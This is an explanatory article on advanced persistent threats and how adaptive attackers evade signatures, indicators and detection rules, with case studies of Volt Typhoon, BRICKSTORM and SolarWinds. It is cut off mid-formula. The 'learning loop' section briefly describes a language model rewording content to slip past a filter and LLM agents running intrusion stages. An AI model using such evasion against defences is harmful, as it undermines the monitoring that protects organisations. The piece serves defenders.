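# Advanced persistent threats and how adaptive attackers evade fixed defences

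## What persistent intruders, fixed defences and adaptive attackers are

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a capable, usually state-backed group that breaks into the networks of organisations it has chosen and keeps hidden access to them, often for months or years. Governments, arms makers and technology firms are typical targets. The group usually wants information, though it may only want to be able to do damage later. Much of the defence against such groups consists of lists of files that earlier intruders used, network addresses they connected to, and events that should raise an alarm. These defences are fixed, in that someone has to write each entry and it stays the same until someone updates it. An adaptive attacker watches how a defence responds and changes behaviour accordingly.

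### Advanced, persistent, threat

In the early 2000s the US military noticed a series of intrusions, which it eventually traced to the Chinese government and gave the classified code name Titan Rain. By 2006, according to Howard in *APT (noun)*, a podcast entry from the security news service CyberWire, officials needed to discuss the intrusions with companies whose staff had no clearance. Greg Rattray, an Air Force colonel, coined the term "advanced persistent threat" for an unclassified briefing to the service's main contractors. He recalled wanting "a construct for a conversation about what was different" from one-off hacking incidents.

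Richard Bejtlich, a former Air Force intelligence officer, defined each word of "advanced persistent threat" in a much-cited blog post, TaoSecurity's *What Is APT and What Does It Want?* (2010). "Advanced" means that the intruder can use a publicly available attack on a well-known flaw, or research new flaws and build custom tools, and chooses according to how well the target defends itself. Crude methods are therefore weak evidence that an intruder lacks skill. Moran (2011) likewise attributes the adversary's sophistication to how it organises its work rather than to its technology.

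"Persistent" means that the intruder has an assignment. Bejtlich compares the group to an intelligence unit that receives directives and works to satisfy its masters. It only needs to be active enough to reach its objectives, so a defender can conclude little from a quiet month. In *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*, the security writer Bruce Schneier contrasts such a group with an ordinary criminal, who wants a thousand credit card numbers and does not care whose. Being harder to rob than most other people is enough protection against that criminal. But an APT wants a particular victim, so Schneier argues that only the absolute level of security matters.

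"Threat" refers to people. In Bejtlich's view, malicious software would mostly be a minor worry if nobody steered it or read what it stole. The people who send the software still have their funding and orders after it is deleted.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formally defines an advanced persistent threat (APT) as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that can attack by several routes, including physical access and deception. It typically tries to establish and extend footholds in an organisation's systems so that it can steal information, undermine the organisation's work, or be ready to do either in future. It pursues the same goals repeatedly over a long period, changes its methods when defenders respond, and stays as active inside the target as its task requires. A group that never adapted to its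 victims' defences would therefore not meet the definition.

### Why the label now covers some criminals

NIST's definition does not mention a state, although NIST has elsewhere used "APT" to mean the skilled teams that nations employ. Bejtlich deliberately excluded groups that steal money, and readers of his post objected at once. One asked why a financial goal should disqualify groups that met every other criterion. An investigator replied that gangs tend to leave once they have the money, whereas an APT keeps compromised machines in reserve. Another reader answered that criminals can also be organised, funded and formally tasked.

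People used the term "advanced persistent threat" (APT) to mean two different things. Zeltser's *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* describes a "who" group, including the security firm Mandiant, that used it for the actions of a particular state, China. Others used it for a style of attack, which anyone could adopt. Commercial interest helped spread the second meaning. Computerworld's *What is an 'Advanced Persistent Threat,' anyway?* traced the security industry's enthusiasm for the term to Google's disclosure that intruders had stolen its intellectual property, and a diarist at the SANS Internet Storm Center complained that vendors and the media had made it a marketing buzzword. Howard also describes the meaning widening, from China to espionage by any state, and then to any operation, including crime, in which a group stays undetected for a long time. He advises people to name the group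 they mean instead.

The wider usage does little harm when writing detection rules, because the traces on a server do not depend on who pays the intruder. It does more harm in planning, because a gang that meets a good defence may rob someone else, while a group ordered to get into one particular company will probably return.

### The stages of an intrusion

Imagine a company of 400 people that makes pumps for ships. A state-backed group wants the drawings of a very quiet pump. It starts with research, reading conference programmes and staff pages until it knows who works on the design. It gains entry when an engineer opens an attachment to an email about a conference she plans to attend. The attachment installs a program that survives a restart and connects to an outside server, which gives the group a foothold. The drawings are not on the engineer's computer, so over several weeks the intruders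 move from machine to machine, partly by using the company's own administrative tools and staff accounts, which defenders call living off the land. They reach the design server, gather the drawings in one place (collection) and send them out (theft). The dwell time is the time from when the engineer opens the attachment to when somebody notices the intrusion.

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the arms maker Lockheed Martin, gave accounts of such intrusions a standard form. It borrowed the military term "kill chain" and divided an intrusion into seven ordered phases. In reconnaissance, the attacker chooses and studies a target. In weaponization, the attacker combines a remote-access program with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, in a single deliverable file. Delivery brings the file in, exploitation triggers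 the code, and installation leaves a lasting way back in. Command and control is the channel through which the attacker gives orders from outside. The last phase is actions on objectives, such as theft.

The phases are called a chain because an intruder has to complete every one, so a defender who blocks any of them stops that attempt. Because the phases happen in order, analysts who notice an intruder at the command-and-control phase know that the five earlier phases have already succeeded, and they should reconstruct each of them. If they block an email at delivery, Hutchins and colleagues recommend analyzing it anyway to work out what would have happened next, because the same backdoor may arrive by another route.

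The kill chain describes in detail how intruders get into a network, but it puts movement, collection and theft into a single phase, although these took up nearly all of the weeks in the pump maker's case. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, built a more detailed catalogue of what intruders do once inside. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes how the catalogue grew out of exercises on a live section of MITRE's own network. One team imitated known intruders and another, assuming the network had already been breached, tried to find them. The two teams needed a common list of what intruders do. MITRE drew up the first version in 2013 and published it in 2015 with 96 techniques.

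ATT&CK has three main levels. A tactic is the goal of an action, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A procedure is the specific way a real group has been seen using a technique. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page adds that the tactics have no fixed order and need not all occur in one intrusion, since intruders' goals change during it. The table shows the pump maker's case alongside both schemes.

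| Stage in the invented case | Kill chain phase | Main ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Reconnaissance, weaponization | Reconnaissance, Resource Development |
| Entry | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access, Execution |
| Foothold | Installation, command and control | Persistence, Command and Control |
| Movement | Actions on objectives | Discovery, Credential Access, Lateral Movement |
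| Collection | Actions on objectives | Collection |
| Theft | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

Attackers can hide from defenders at any stage. ATT&CK long listed this under a tactic called Defense Evasion, which older reports still cite. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, and the current version, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques for company networks, along with entries on 178 groups. Those groups include criminals. Strom and colleagues allowed for financially motivated groups from the start, and MITRE's *Updates* (2024) reported better coverage of them.

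### How signatures, indicators and rules match

A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies known malicious code. NIST's glossary entry *signature* gives the example of a binary string in a virus. The most exact kind of signature is a file's fingerprint, or hash: a number that a standard calculation produces from the file's entire contents. Take a text file that contains only the word "hello", and a copy in which the first letter is a capital. The common SHA-256 calculation gives these fingerprints:

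| Contents | SHA-256 fingerprint |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

The two fingerprints agree in 3 of their 64 positions. Chance alone would give about 4, since each position has 16 possible values. The fingerprints therefore don't show that the files are nearly the same, and a defence that compares them can only detect whether files are identical. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a trivial change to a malicious file is enough to prevent detection by its hash.

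A signature can also be a string of bytes that a scanner looks for anywhere in a file. The string "ello" matches both versions of the text file, so it still works after the change that defeated the fingerprint. But it also matches "yellow" and "cello". Looser patterns work for longer but flag more harmless files, and every kind of detection involves this trade-off.

An indicator is an observable trace of a known intrusion, such as a file fingerprint, a network address or a domain name. Suppose another victim of the group that attacked the pump maker publishes the address of the outside server. The pump maker adds the address to a list in its firewall, which checks the destination of every outgoing connection against the list. As with fingerprints, the match must be exact, so a connection to a server at a new address gets through. Hutchins and colleagues use "indicator" more broadly, to include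 descriptions of behaviour.

Defenders more often detect behaviour with a detection rule, a written condition on logged events that raises an alert when it is met. The pump maker might have a rule that raises an alert when a single account opens more than 500 drawings within an hour. Because this rule doesn't depend on a particular file or address, it would work against a group that nobody had seen before. ATT&CK now supplies material for such rules. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) reported that version 18 introduced "analytics", detection logic for particular platforms. The current version has 1,770 of them for company networks.

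A rule about behaviour is still static, because the number 500 stays at 500 until somebody edits it. A detector that machine learning has derived from examples is also static until somebody retrains it.

### False alarms and missed detections

Every detector makes two kinds of error. It sometimes flags harmless activity as malicious, which is called a false positive or false alarm, and sometimes lets malicious activity pass, which is called a false negative or missed detection. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) treats both as unavoidable.

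The pump maker's rule shows how catching more intruders can mean more false alarms (the figures are again invented). Its 400 employees each work 40 hours a week, which makes 16,000 account-hours. If staff legitimately open more than 500 drawings in one of every 1,000 account-hours, the rule produces 16 false alarms a week. An intruder who copies 300 drawings an hour never sets it off. Lowering the limit to 100 catches that intruder, but if one legitimate hour in 50 exceeds 100, the security team has to find the real alert among 320 false alarms a week. A firm with different working habits would get different numbers from the same rule, which is why NIST (2003) defines the false-alarm rate for a given environment and period.

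The same rule can produce both errors. Strom and colleagues discuss the Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to find out where they are, but technicians also run it constantly to fix connections, so an alert on every use would overwhelm analysts. Intruders can also get the same information by other means, which a rule about that command would miss. Strom and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to detect every technique in ATT&CK, or even every procedure for one technique, because intruders keep changing and defenders cannot know all the variants in advance. A vendor that claims to "cover" a technique may detect only one way of carrying it out.

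### The learning loop

An adaptive attacker acts, observes what happens and adjusts the next attempt. The observation can be as simple as seeing that a connection works or that an account has stopped working. The attacker's goal is evasion, which means changing an attack so that the detector misses it but it still does its job. The attack must still work to count as evasion, because anyone can get a file that does nothing past a detector.

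Lockheed Martin's analysts published a case in which human attackers and defenders adapted to each other. On 3 March 2009, five employees received an email about an aerospace association's business, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The analysts caught it and recorded its traces. The next day, another email arrived from the same sender's address with the same exploit, but with a new subject and through a different network address. The defenders used the repeated traces to block it. On 23 March, the group sent an email with a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint attachment containing an exploit that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. The defenders detected it ten days before Microsoft acknowledged the flaw, because it came through the same network address as the 4 March email and carried the same backdoor as both earlier attempts.

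Hutchins and colleagues infer that persistence can become a liability for the attacker, because a defender can match any part that the attacker reuses. They deny that such attackers have any inherent advantage, provided that defenders update faster than attackers change. Their example is a single case, which the company chose to illustrate its own method, and the group in it did reuse its tools. For the general claim, they argue that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure because an intrusion would otherwise be uneconomic. If replacing every part were cheap, the email of 23 March might well have got through. They make a similar concession, that defenders who look only at what happens after the exploit would have lost to a group that simply swapped its backdoor and installer.

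A person, a search algorithm or a language model can run the loop, and each adapts in a different way. Suppose an online noticeboard has a filter that rejects any post containing the word "hello". Each attempt to see whether the filter reacts is a query. A person whose post is rejected thinks about the likely reason and writes "good morning" instead. A search algorithm generates variants mechanically, without using the meaning of the words, then submits them and keeps whatever passes, so it needs many queries and a response that a program can read. A language model takes the rejected post and the rejection notice as input and produces a rewording that keeps the meaning. This may take only a few tries, but the model's guess about the filter may be wrong.

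An experiment in which a search algorithm beats a detector after thousands of queries is therefore weak evidence about a human team that can send only three emails a month. Some attacks combine automated and human adaptation. In an agentic offensive framework, language-model agents plan and run stages of an intrusion towards a goal that a person has set. The model may adjust individual attempts while people decide, over a much longer period, which organisation to target next.

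## Deciding which intruder to plan for

A defence that makes a criminal give up may only delay a group with orders to get in, so a defender has to decide which intruder to plan for before judging whether a defence is good enough. The choice depends on who would want the organisation's data or access, how long they would stay, what they can afford, and what they would do if somebody found them.

People tend to answer the first question too narrowly, by listing only their own secrets. The pump maker might list its drawings, but its engineers may also be able to connect remotely to pumps on customers' ships. A group with no interest in pumps might want that connection, and might break into the small firm that runs the pump maker's computers to get it. A criminal needs only a company that loses money every day its systems are down.

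A group's resources include staff and patience as well as money, and it may use far fewer of them than it could. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have been exploiting flaws that date as far back as 2014, according to the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), a joint advisory from agencies in seven countries.

### Espionage: Warp Panda and BRICKSTORM

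The security firm CrowdStrike uses the name Warp Panda for a group that it links to China and has traced back to at least 2022. According to CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA*, investigators found the group in American legal, technology and manufacturing firms in the summer of 2025, and it had been inside one of them since late 2023. In at least one intrusion, it opened the email of employees who worked on subjects that interest the Chinese government. It also downloaded files about one victim's network engineering and incident response teams, which could help an intruder predict how the victim would react to a break-in.

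The group's main tool is BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that lets an intruder return to a machine, run commands on it and relay traffic through it. Most companies watch their laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what happens on a machine and reports anything suspicious. Intruders put BRICKSTORM on machines that cannot run EDR, which include most firewalls, storage boxes and other appliances, and some of the systems that manage a company's virtual machines. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies often leave appliances out of their inventories and central logs. BRICKSTORM also poses as a legitimate process, and CrowdStrike saw Warp Panda clear logs, alter the dates on files and run virtual machines that the management server had no record of.

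Yoder and colleagues, who investigate break-ins for Google's Mandiant, found that intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed undetected for 393 days on average. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, describes one victim whose intruders kept access from April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025, about 17 months. The victims known to CISA were mostly government bodies and information technology companies, while those Mandiant reported were mostly law firms, technology companies, online software providers and outsourcing firms. Yoder and colleagues think some of these firms were valuable as a way into their customers' networks and as a source of data for finding new software flaws.

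Two cases show what such a group does when it is found. In one that Yoder and colleagues investigated, the victim had already begun its response when the intruder installed a copy of BRICKSTORM set to stay silent until a date months ahead. The Hacker News (2026) reported the other case, from the security firm Volexity, in which an intruder had been inside an organisation for at least 18 months before its discovery in September 2025. The victim removed the intruder, which came back with stolen administrator passwords. Investigators then learned that it had also broken into the company that managed the victim's IT, probably its original way in, so cleaning the victim's own network could not have solved the problem. A defender who plans for espionage has to assume a second attempt, perhaps through a supplier.

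### Preparing for disruption: Volt Typhoon

In February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* warned about a Chinese state group commonly known as Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, and had kept access to some victims for at least five years. Some victims were small but provided critical services to larger organisations or important places, so a small utility near a military port should not assume it is too small to be a target.

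CISA and its partners concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumping water. They did not think its behaviour fitted ordinary espionage. Once it had working accounts, it did little except learn about the network and renew its access. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

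A spy might be just as quiet, so the group's choice of targets and the direction in which it moved are stronger evidence than its stealth. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and was in a position to reach another. China denies involvement. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* later reported a change in the group's behaviour. The industrial security firm Dragos found that during 2025 the group had been stealing sensor and operational data, which would help someone plan a disruption.

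Volt Typhoon is still active. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported on 28 October that the group had infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks through "Silent Train", a set of hijacked devices that it rotates rapidly. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. The group lost some equipment in the crackdown and replaced it. Hijacked devices are plentiful. Another such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000, according to *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). A list of hostile addresses becomes less useful as the group moves to new devices.

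Utilities may be unable to remove this kind of intruder in time, so they also have to plan for working without some of their systems. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in May CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme to help utilities keep delivering vital services while under attack.

### Why living off the land defeats signatures

Volt Typhoon rarely runs malware once it is inside a network. Instead, it uses the victim's own tools and accounts, a technique known as living off the land. CISA attributes the group's long stays to this technique and to its careful concealment.

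Suppose an administrator at the pump maker signs in on Tuesday morning and uses a standard Windows tool to list the machines on the network. On Wednesday an intruder signs in with her password and does the same. The sign-in succeeds because the password is right, and a scanner that checks the tool's fingerprint gets the same result as on Tuesday because the file is the same. If the intruder connects through a hijacked home router that nobody has reported, the address is not on any list of indicators. A signature for the tool can't identify who is using it, so it would match both sessions, and blocking the tool would stop the administrator from doing her job.

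The intruder's actions still leave records, but the actions look wrong only in context, which is the argument for monitoring behaviour. A fixed rule can also use context, such as one that raises an alert when an administrator signs in at night, but an intruder can anticipate it. CISA reports that Volt Typhoon studied victims' security measures and staff habits before breaking in, and that in some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to set off alerts.

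The camouflage is imperfect. Investigators have seen Volt Typhoon adjust and repeat commands as if experimenting, which an administrator who knew the network would need to do less often. The group also deletes selected logs, presumably because they would reveal its activity.

Warp Panda uses both valid accounts and malware, and a signature can match the malware. Yoder and colleagues never saw the same BRICKSTORM file or control domain at two victims, so an exact fingerprint from one case would not have helped in the next. Looser byte patterns, however, were the most effective way to find the program on appliances. In several cases the intruder had already deleted the malware and investigators found it only in old backups, so the signature helped establish what had happened but came too late to stop it.

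### Criminals who want to be paid quickly

Ransomware crews lock a victim's data, or threaten to publish it, and demand money. They attack many industries, since almost any organisation may pay. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that crews using the Akira and Qilin ransomware went after backups, identity services and the systems that manage virtual machines, so that victims could not recover on their own. These crews need to stay hidden only until they are ready to demand money. In 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, Mandiant, 2026).

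Often one gang breaks in and another carries out the extortion. The first may use a malicious advertisement or a fake browser update, and the break-in looks like a minor infection. The median time before the second gang had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first gang now often installs the second gang's tools during the initial infection. A defender therefore has very little time to act on the minor alert. Breakout time, the time an intruder takes to reach a second machine, matters more against these gangs than against a spy who will stay for a year.

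Criminals also use valid accounts, so a defender cannot tell a criminal from a spy by whether the intruder lives off the land. SecurityWeek reported that deceptive phone calls were the most common way into cloud systems in Mandiant's cases, at 23%, largely because of the groups ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. A caller who persuades a help desk to reset a password gets a working account without leaving a malicious file behind.

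How long the intruder stays is a better guide. Mandiant put the median dwell time across all its 2025 cases at 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and get valid accounts from their employers.

These figures also imply that at least half of the remaining cases, which include the criminal ones, must have lasted 14 days or less. At least half of all cases were that short, but at most half of the espionage and North Korean cases can have been, since their medians were 122 days.

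| | Warp Panda | Volt Typhoon | Ransomware crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they want | Documents, email, a way into customers | The ability to interrupt essential services | Payment |
| How long they stay | Often more than a year | At least five years at some victims | Probably two weeks or less in most cases |
| What they can afford | New exploits, custom tools, long waits | New exploits and years of upkeep with no immediate return | Whatever the likely ransom justifies |
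| What they do if found | Plant another backdoor, or return through a supplier | Replace lost equipment and try the same victims again | Often announce themselves first, after attacking the backups |
| What the victim needs most | Old logs, and a view of its appliances and suppliers | A way to keep working without the affected systems | Backups the crew cannot reach, and a fast response |

### The intrusions nobody counts

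Dwell time ends with discovery, so nobody can calculate it for an undiscovered intrusion. In an invented example, ten espionage intrusions begin on the same day. Defenders discover three of them, after 60, 120 and 200 days, and miss the other seven. The published median is 120 days, although most of the intruders are still inside on day 200. If a better tool then uncovers a fourth intrusion on day 700, the median rises to 160 days, and the defenders appear to have got worse although they have improved. A rise like the one from 11 to 14 days is therefore hard to interpret. Mandiant thinks it probably reflects the number of espionage and North Korean cases.

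This bias has little effect on ransomware, because a crew has to reveal itself to collect its money. It mainly hides spies and groups like Volt Typhoon, so the real difference in how long criminals and state groups stay in a network is probably larger than in Mandiant's figures. Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters that Volt Typhoon has compromised sites that "we will never find". He expects that many water utilities will never have the skills to look. Dragos estimates that fewer than one in ten operational technology networks have monitoring that would detect such activity, according to CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026). Dragos sells industrial security, so it benefits from such claims, but US officials have also said that any count of Volt Typhoon's victims is probably too low.

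Even when an intrusion is discovered, its recorded dwell time may be too short, because investigators can only date the start from the earliest surviving trace. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, date Volt Typhoon's campaign from mid-2021, but by February 2024 CISA had seen signs of access going back at least five years, to early 2019 or before. Many companies keep logs for 90 days. If they discovered an intruder after 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, their logs would cover only the last 23% of the stay. In many cases, Yoder and colleagues could not establish how the intruder had got in, because the logs from that time no longer existed.

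The 393 days and the 122 days are not directly comparable. The first is an average for intrusions involving one malware family, BRICKSTORM, and a few very long cases can raise it. The second is a median for all of Mandiant's espionage cases. Both still help in deciding how long to keep logs. A company that kept logs for 122 days would have lost those from the start of about half of the espionage intrusions. Mandiant recommends keeping the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year, but even a year is shorter than the average BRICKSTORM stay.

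### Mistakes in choosing an intruder

Crime is the sensible starting point for almost everyone, although some defenders plan for the group they have read most about. Of the attacker groups that Mandiant tracked in 2025, 41% wanted money and 16% were spies, though those percentages count groups rather than incidents and leave out undiscovered spies. Volt Typhoon is not necessarily the most likely intruder at a company that makes pumps, even though the FBI's director once linked it to "the defining threat of our generation". A defender can add a state group if the answer to the first question gives a specific reason to. The pump maker's drawings are such a reason, so it should plan for both a ransomware crew and a group like Warp Panda. It would need to add Volt Typhoon if it also maintained the pumps at a waterworks.

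Some defenders trust attribution too much. MITRE's *BRICKSTORM* (2026) lists five names for Chinese state-linked actors that have used the backdoor of that name, including Warp Panda and Sylvanite. According to Dragos, Sylvanite breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. A power company that finds BRICKSTORM therefore cannot tell from the malware whether the intruder wants its documents or a way to cut off the electricity. *CISA publishes malware analysis report detailing China-affiliated actors targeting government facilities* (Beard, 2025) quotes a CISA official warning that intruders using BRICKSTORM were seeking both long-term access and "potential sabotage".

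The names are uncertain. CrowdStrike has seen only Warp Panda use BRICKSTORM, though it acknowledges reports that several groups may share it. Volexity calls the intruder in its case VerdantBamboo, which it thinks overlaps with Warp Panda and with a group that Google calls UNC5221. Others have treated UNC5221 as the same group as Silk Typhoon, but Google disagrees. Each company defines its groups from the incidents it has seen, so two names may refer to the same people, or one name to several teams. What the intruder reached is a more reliable basis for a plan than its name. If it reached the control systems, the victim should prepare for disruption.

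Treating every incident as an APT is also risky. Investigators who suspect a spy may watch for a while before removing anything, to learn how far the intruder has got. If the intruder is a ransomware crew, the company could lose its backups during that delay. The opposite error, deleting one malicious file and closing the case, can leave a spy with access. Yoder and colleagues found that intruders using BRICKSTORM typically worked through one compromised appliance and kept two or more others in reserve.

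The pump maker can follow Mandiant's advice to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent without assuming that each one is an APT. It can isolate an infected laptop immediately and investigate at length only if it finds signs that an ordinary infection would not explain. One such sign is a firewall or storage device signing in to a Windows computer, which Yoder and colleagues say should rarely happen.

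## Estimating how long a signature stays useful

A signature or indicator helps only while intruders still use what it describes. The pump maker can get lists of files, addresses and domains that ransomware crews and groups like Warp Panda have used. To judge how useful those lists are, it needs to know how easily intruders can abandon the listed items and how long the items take to reach the company.

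### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013 Mandiant published a report on a Chinese group it called APT1, with long appendices of indicators. The security analyst David Bianco noticed that defenders were mostly searching their traffic for the listed domain names and paying much less attention to an appendix on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. He responded with the Pyramid of Pain, a diagram that ranks types of indicator by how much trouble an attacker faces when a defender detects and blocks them. In a follow-up post, *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), he suggested using the ranking to choose which traces to look for at each phase of the kill chain.

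File hashes rank lowest because an attacker can change a file's hash by slightly editing the file. The BRICKSTORM cases fit this ranking well.

IP addresses come next. Attackers can rent thousands of them, or use an anonymising service that changes them so often that, in Bianco's view, they may not notice losing one. Volt Typhoon's rotating networks of hijacked devices support this ranking. Changing an address takes more work if the attacker has written it into the malware itself.

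A domain name is slightly harder to replace, because someone has to register, pay for and host it, and a new one can take a day or two to become visible across the internet. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied what happened after law enforcement seized the domains of services that sell denial-of-service attacks, in December 2022 and May 2023. Some operators gave up, but many tried to return promptly. A few had spare domains ready, while many bought new ones only after the seizure, and their sites were often slow to come back. Losing a domain probably hurts these services more than it would hurt a spy, because they need customers to find them.

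One set of figures fits the ranking badly at this level. In January 2023, Paine and colleagues counted the entries in AlienVault, an open community for sharing indicators. They found 5.5 million SHA-256 hashes, 5.4 million ordinary IP addresses, 65 million domain names, about 27,000 malware families and 631 groups. If attackers create more of whatever is easier to change, the counts should fall at every step up the pyramid, but there were twelve domain names for every IP address. They suggest that some malware generates domain names automatically, and that attackers keep registering names that resemble real organisations. The counts are weak evidence for or against the ranking, because there would be fewer groups than files even if attackers changed nothing.

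The middle level contains network and host artifacts, which are distinctive traces such as the text a tool sends to identify itself to a web server, or a file it leaves in an unusual place. An attacker can get past a rule that looks for one by working out which trace it detects and reconfiguring the tool. Bianco concedes that the fix may be trivial, and it often is for users of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing defences that many intruders also use, because its makers designed it to let users alter such traces.

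The level above artifacts is tools. If a defender can recognise a tool in many ways, the attacker has to find or write another and learn to use it. The looser byte patterns used to find BRICKSTORM belong at this level. But replacing a tool is easy for criminals who rent theirs. When law enforcement disrupted LummaC2, a program that steals passwords, Vidar and similar programs partly replaced it, according to the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future (2026).

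Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top of the pyramid. A defender who detects the attacker's behaviour, whatever tool the attacker uses, forces the attacker to learn a new way of working. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense built on this idea to help defenders write detections that are hard to evade.

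*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) tested the advantage of behavioural detections in a hypothetical case. It compared automatically drafted detection plans for a campaign by APT28, a Russian state group, and assessed which detections would still work if the group replaced every address, domain and hash. A plan drafted by simple text search had 14 detections and would lose two-thirds of them, leaving about five. Plans drafted with a graph of how the facts in the reports were connected had only six to eight, but would keep them all. The difference in surviving detections is therefore modest, and APT28 was not observed making the change.

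The ranking is mostly an experienced practitioner's judgement. Paine and colleagues say the trade-offs between pain for the attacker, fragility and precision still need research. They expect more false alarms towards the top of the pyramid, where an intruder living off the land can look like an administrator.

### How much the feeds cover

Most companies get their indicators from threat-intelligence feeds, which are lists that vendors, volunteers or groups of companies compile and update. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) examined 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes, collected between December 2017 and July 2018. Over 97% of the addresses listed for malware servers, botnets, attempted exploits or spam appeared in only one feed. The figure was 73% for machines that scan the internet and 88% for machines that guess passwords. Data from 2016 for most of the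 same address feeds gave similar results. Almost none of the 944,257 entries in the largest hash feed appeared in the other seven. Feeds on the same subject would overlap much more if each listed most of the threats it was meant to track.

Overlap is only indirect evidence of coverage, but Li and colleagues could measure coverage of scanners more directly. They used a monitored block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses, which almost any machine scanning at random will eventually contact. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scan feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%. They probably miss even more of the spies who contact a handful of chosen targets, since scanning is among the most conspicuous things an attacker can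 do.

Subscribing to more feeds also brings in more mistakes. In the same study, 21 of the 47 address feeds listed addresses that belonged to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox. A company that automatically blocked every listed address might have cut its programmers off from GitHub.

Even expensive feeds can have little overlap. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a part of the market where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences forbid customers to share the data, so one of the researchers analysed it as an intern at a company that subscribed to both. For 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track between 2013 and 2018, the average overlap was 2.8% for addresses, 4.0% for domains and 2.5% for hashes. The vendors may define some of the groups differently, which would lower those figures.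 But the overlap was also small when the researchers ignored group names: over five months in 2018, 13% of one vendor's indicators appeared in the second vendor's list, and 1.3% of the second vendor's appeared in the first's.

The overlap may be this small because each vendor misses most of what a group does, in which case buying a second subscription fills some of the gap. Or the group may use different files and servers for each victim. Vendors with different customers would then see different indicators even if both did their work perfectly, and a second subscription would add little.

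Feeds do better against attackers who are less selective. *BotScan* (2026) describes a search for the servers that control botnets of hijacked household devices. In 20 days, the search found 514 live servers that an earlier round had missed, and well-known feeds had reported all but 48 of them. The researchers looked in parts of the internet where they already knew of such servers, which probably makes the feeds' coverage look better than it is.

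### SolarWinds and the indicator that fits one machine

In 2020 a group that Microsoft calls Nobelium tampered with updates to network-management software made by SolarWinds. Customers started receiving the updates in late March. The updates gave every victim the same backdoor, which contacted the same domain, but at most companies the intruders did little more. On a small number of machines they also installed an implant that let them work by hand.

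Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) found that the intruders had prepared this implant separately for each machine. The file, its name, its location and the details of how it communicated were different each time. No two implants that Microsoft examined used the same control domain. The intruders even varied the passwords on their archives and the names of their log files.

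If investigators at one victim had found an implant and published its hash and control domain within the hour, another victim could have checked every computer it owned against them and found nothing, even though the same intruders were inside. The indicators might not even have helped the first victim find the other infected machines on its own network. Microsoft believes the intruders intended this, both to stop a victim from identifying all its compromised machines and to stop victims from helping each other.

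Microsoft called this degree of variation an incredible effort that it did not normally see from other attackers, though using language models to rewrite malware could reduce that effort. The intruders still left some regularities. Many of the implants had internal names that began with the same letters, so a looser signature could have matched several of them. The backdoor in the updates was also a shared weakness. Microsoft thinks the intruders kept it as separate as they could from the implants so that finding an implant would not lead a company to the backdoor. Nobody outside the group had the shared domain as an indicator until the intrusion was discovered in December 2020.

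### What a delay costs

Suppose that an attacker is equally likely to abandon a server on any given day, however long it has been in use. The lifetimes of such servers then follow an exponential distribution. If the mean lifetime is L days and an indicator reaches defenders d days after the attacker starts using the server, the chance that the server is still in use is

exp(−d/L)

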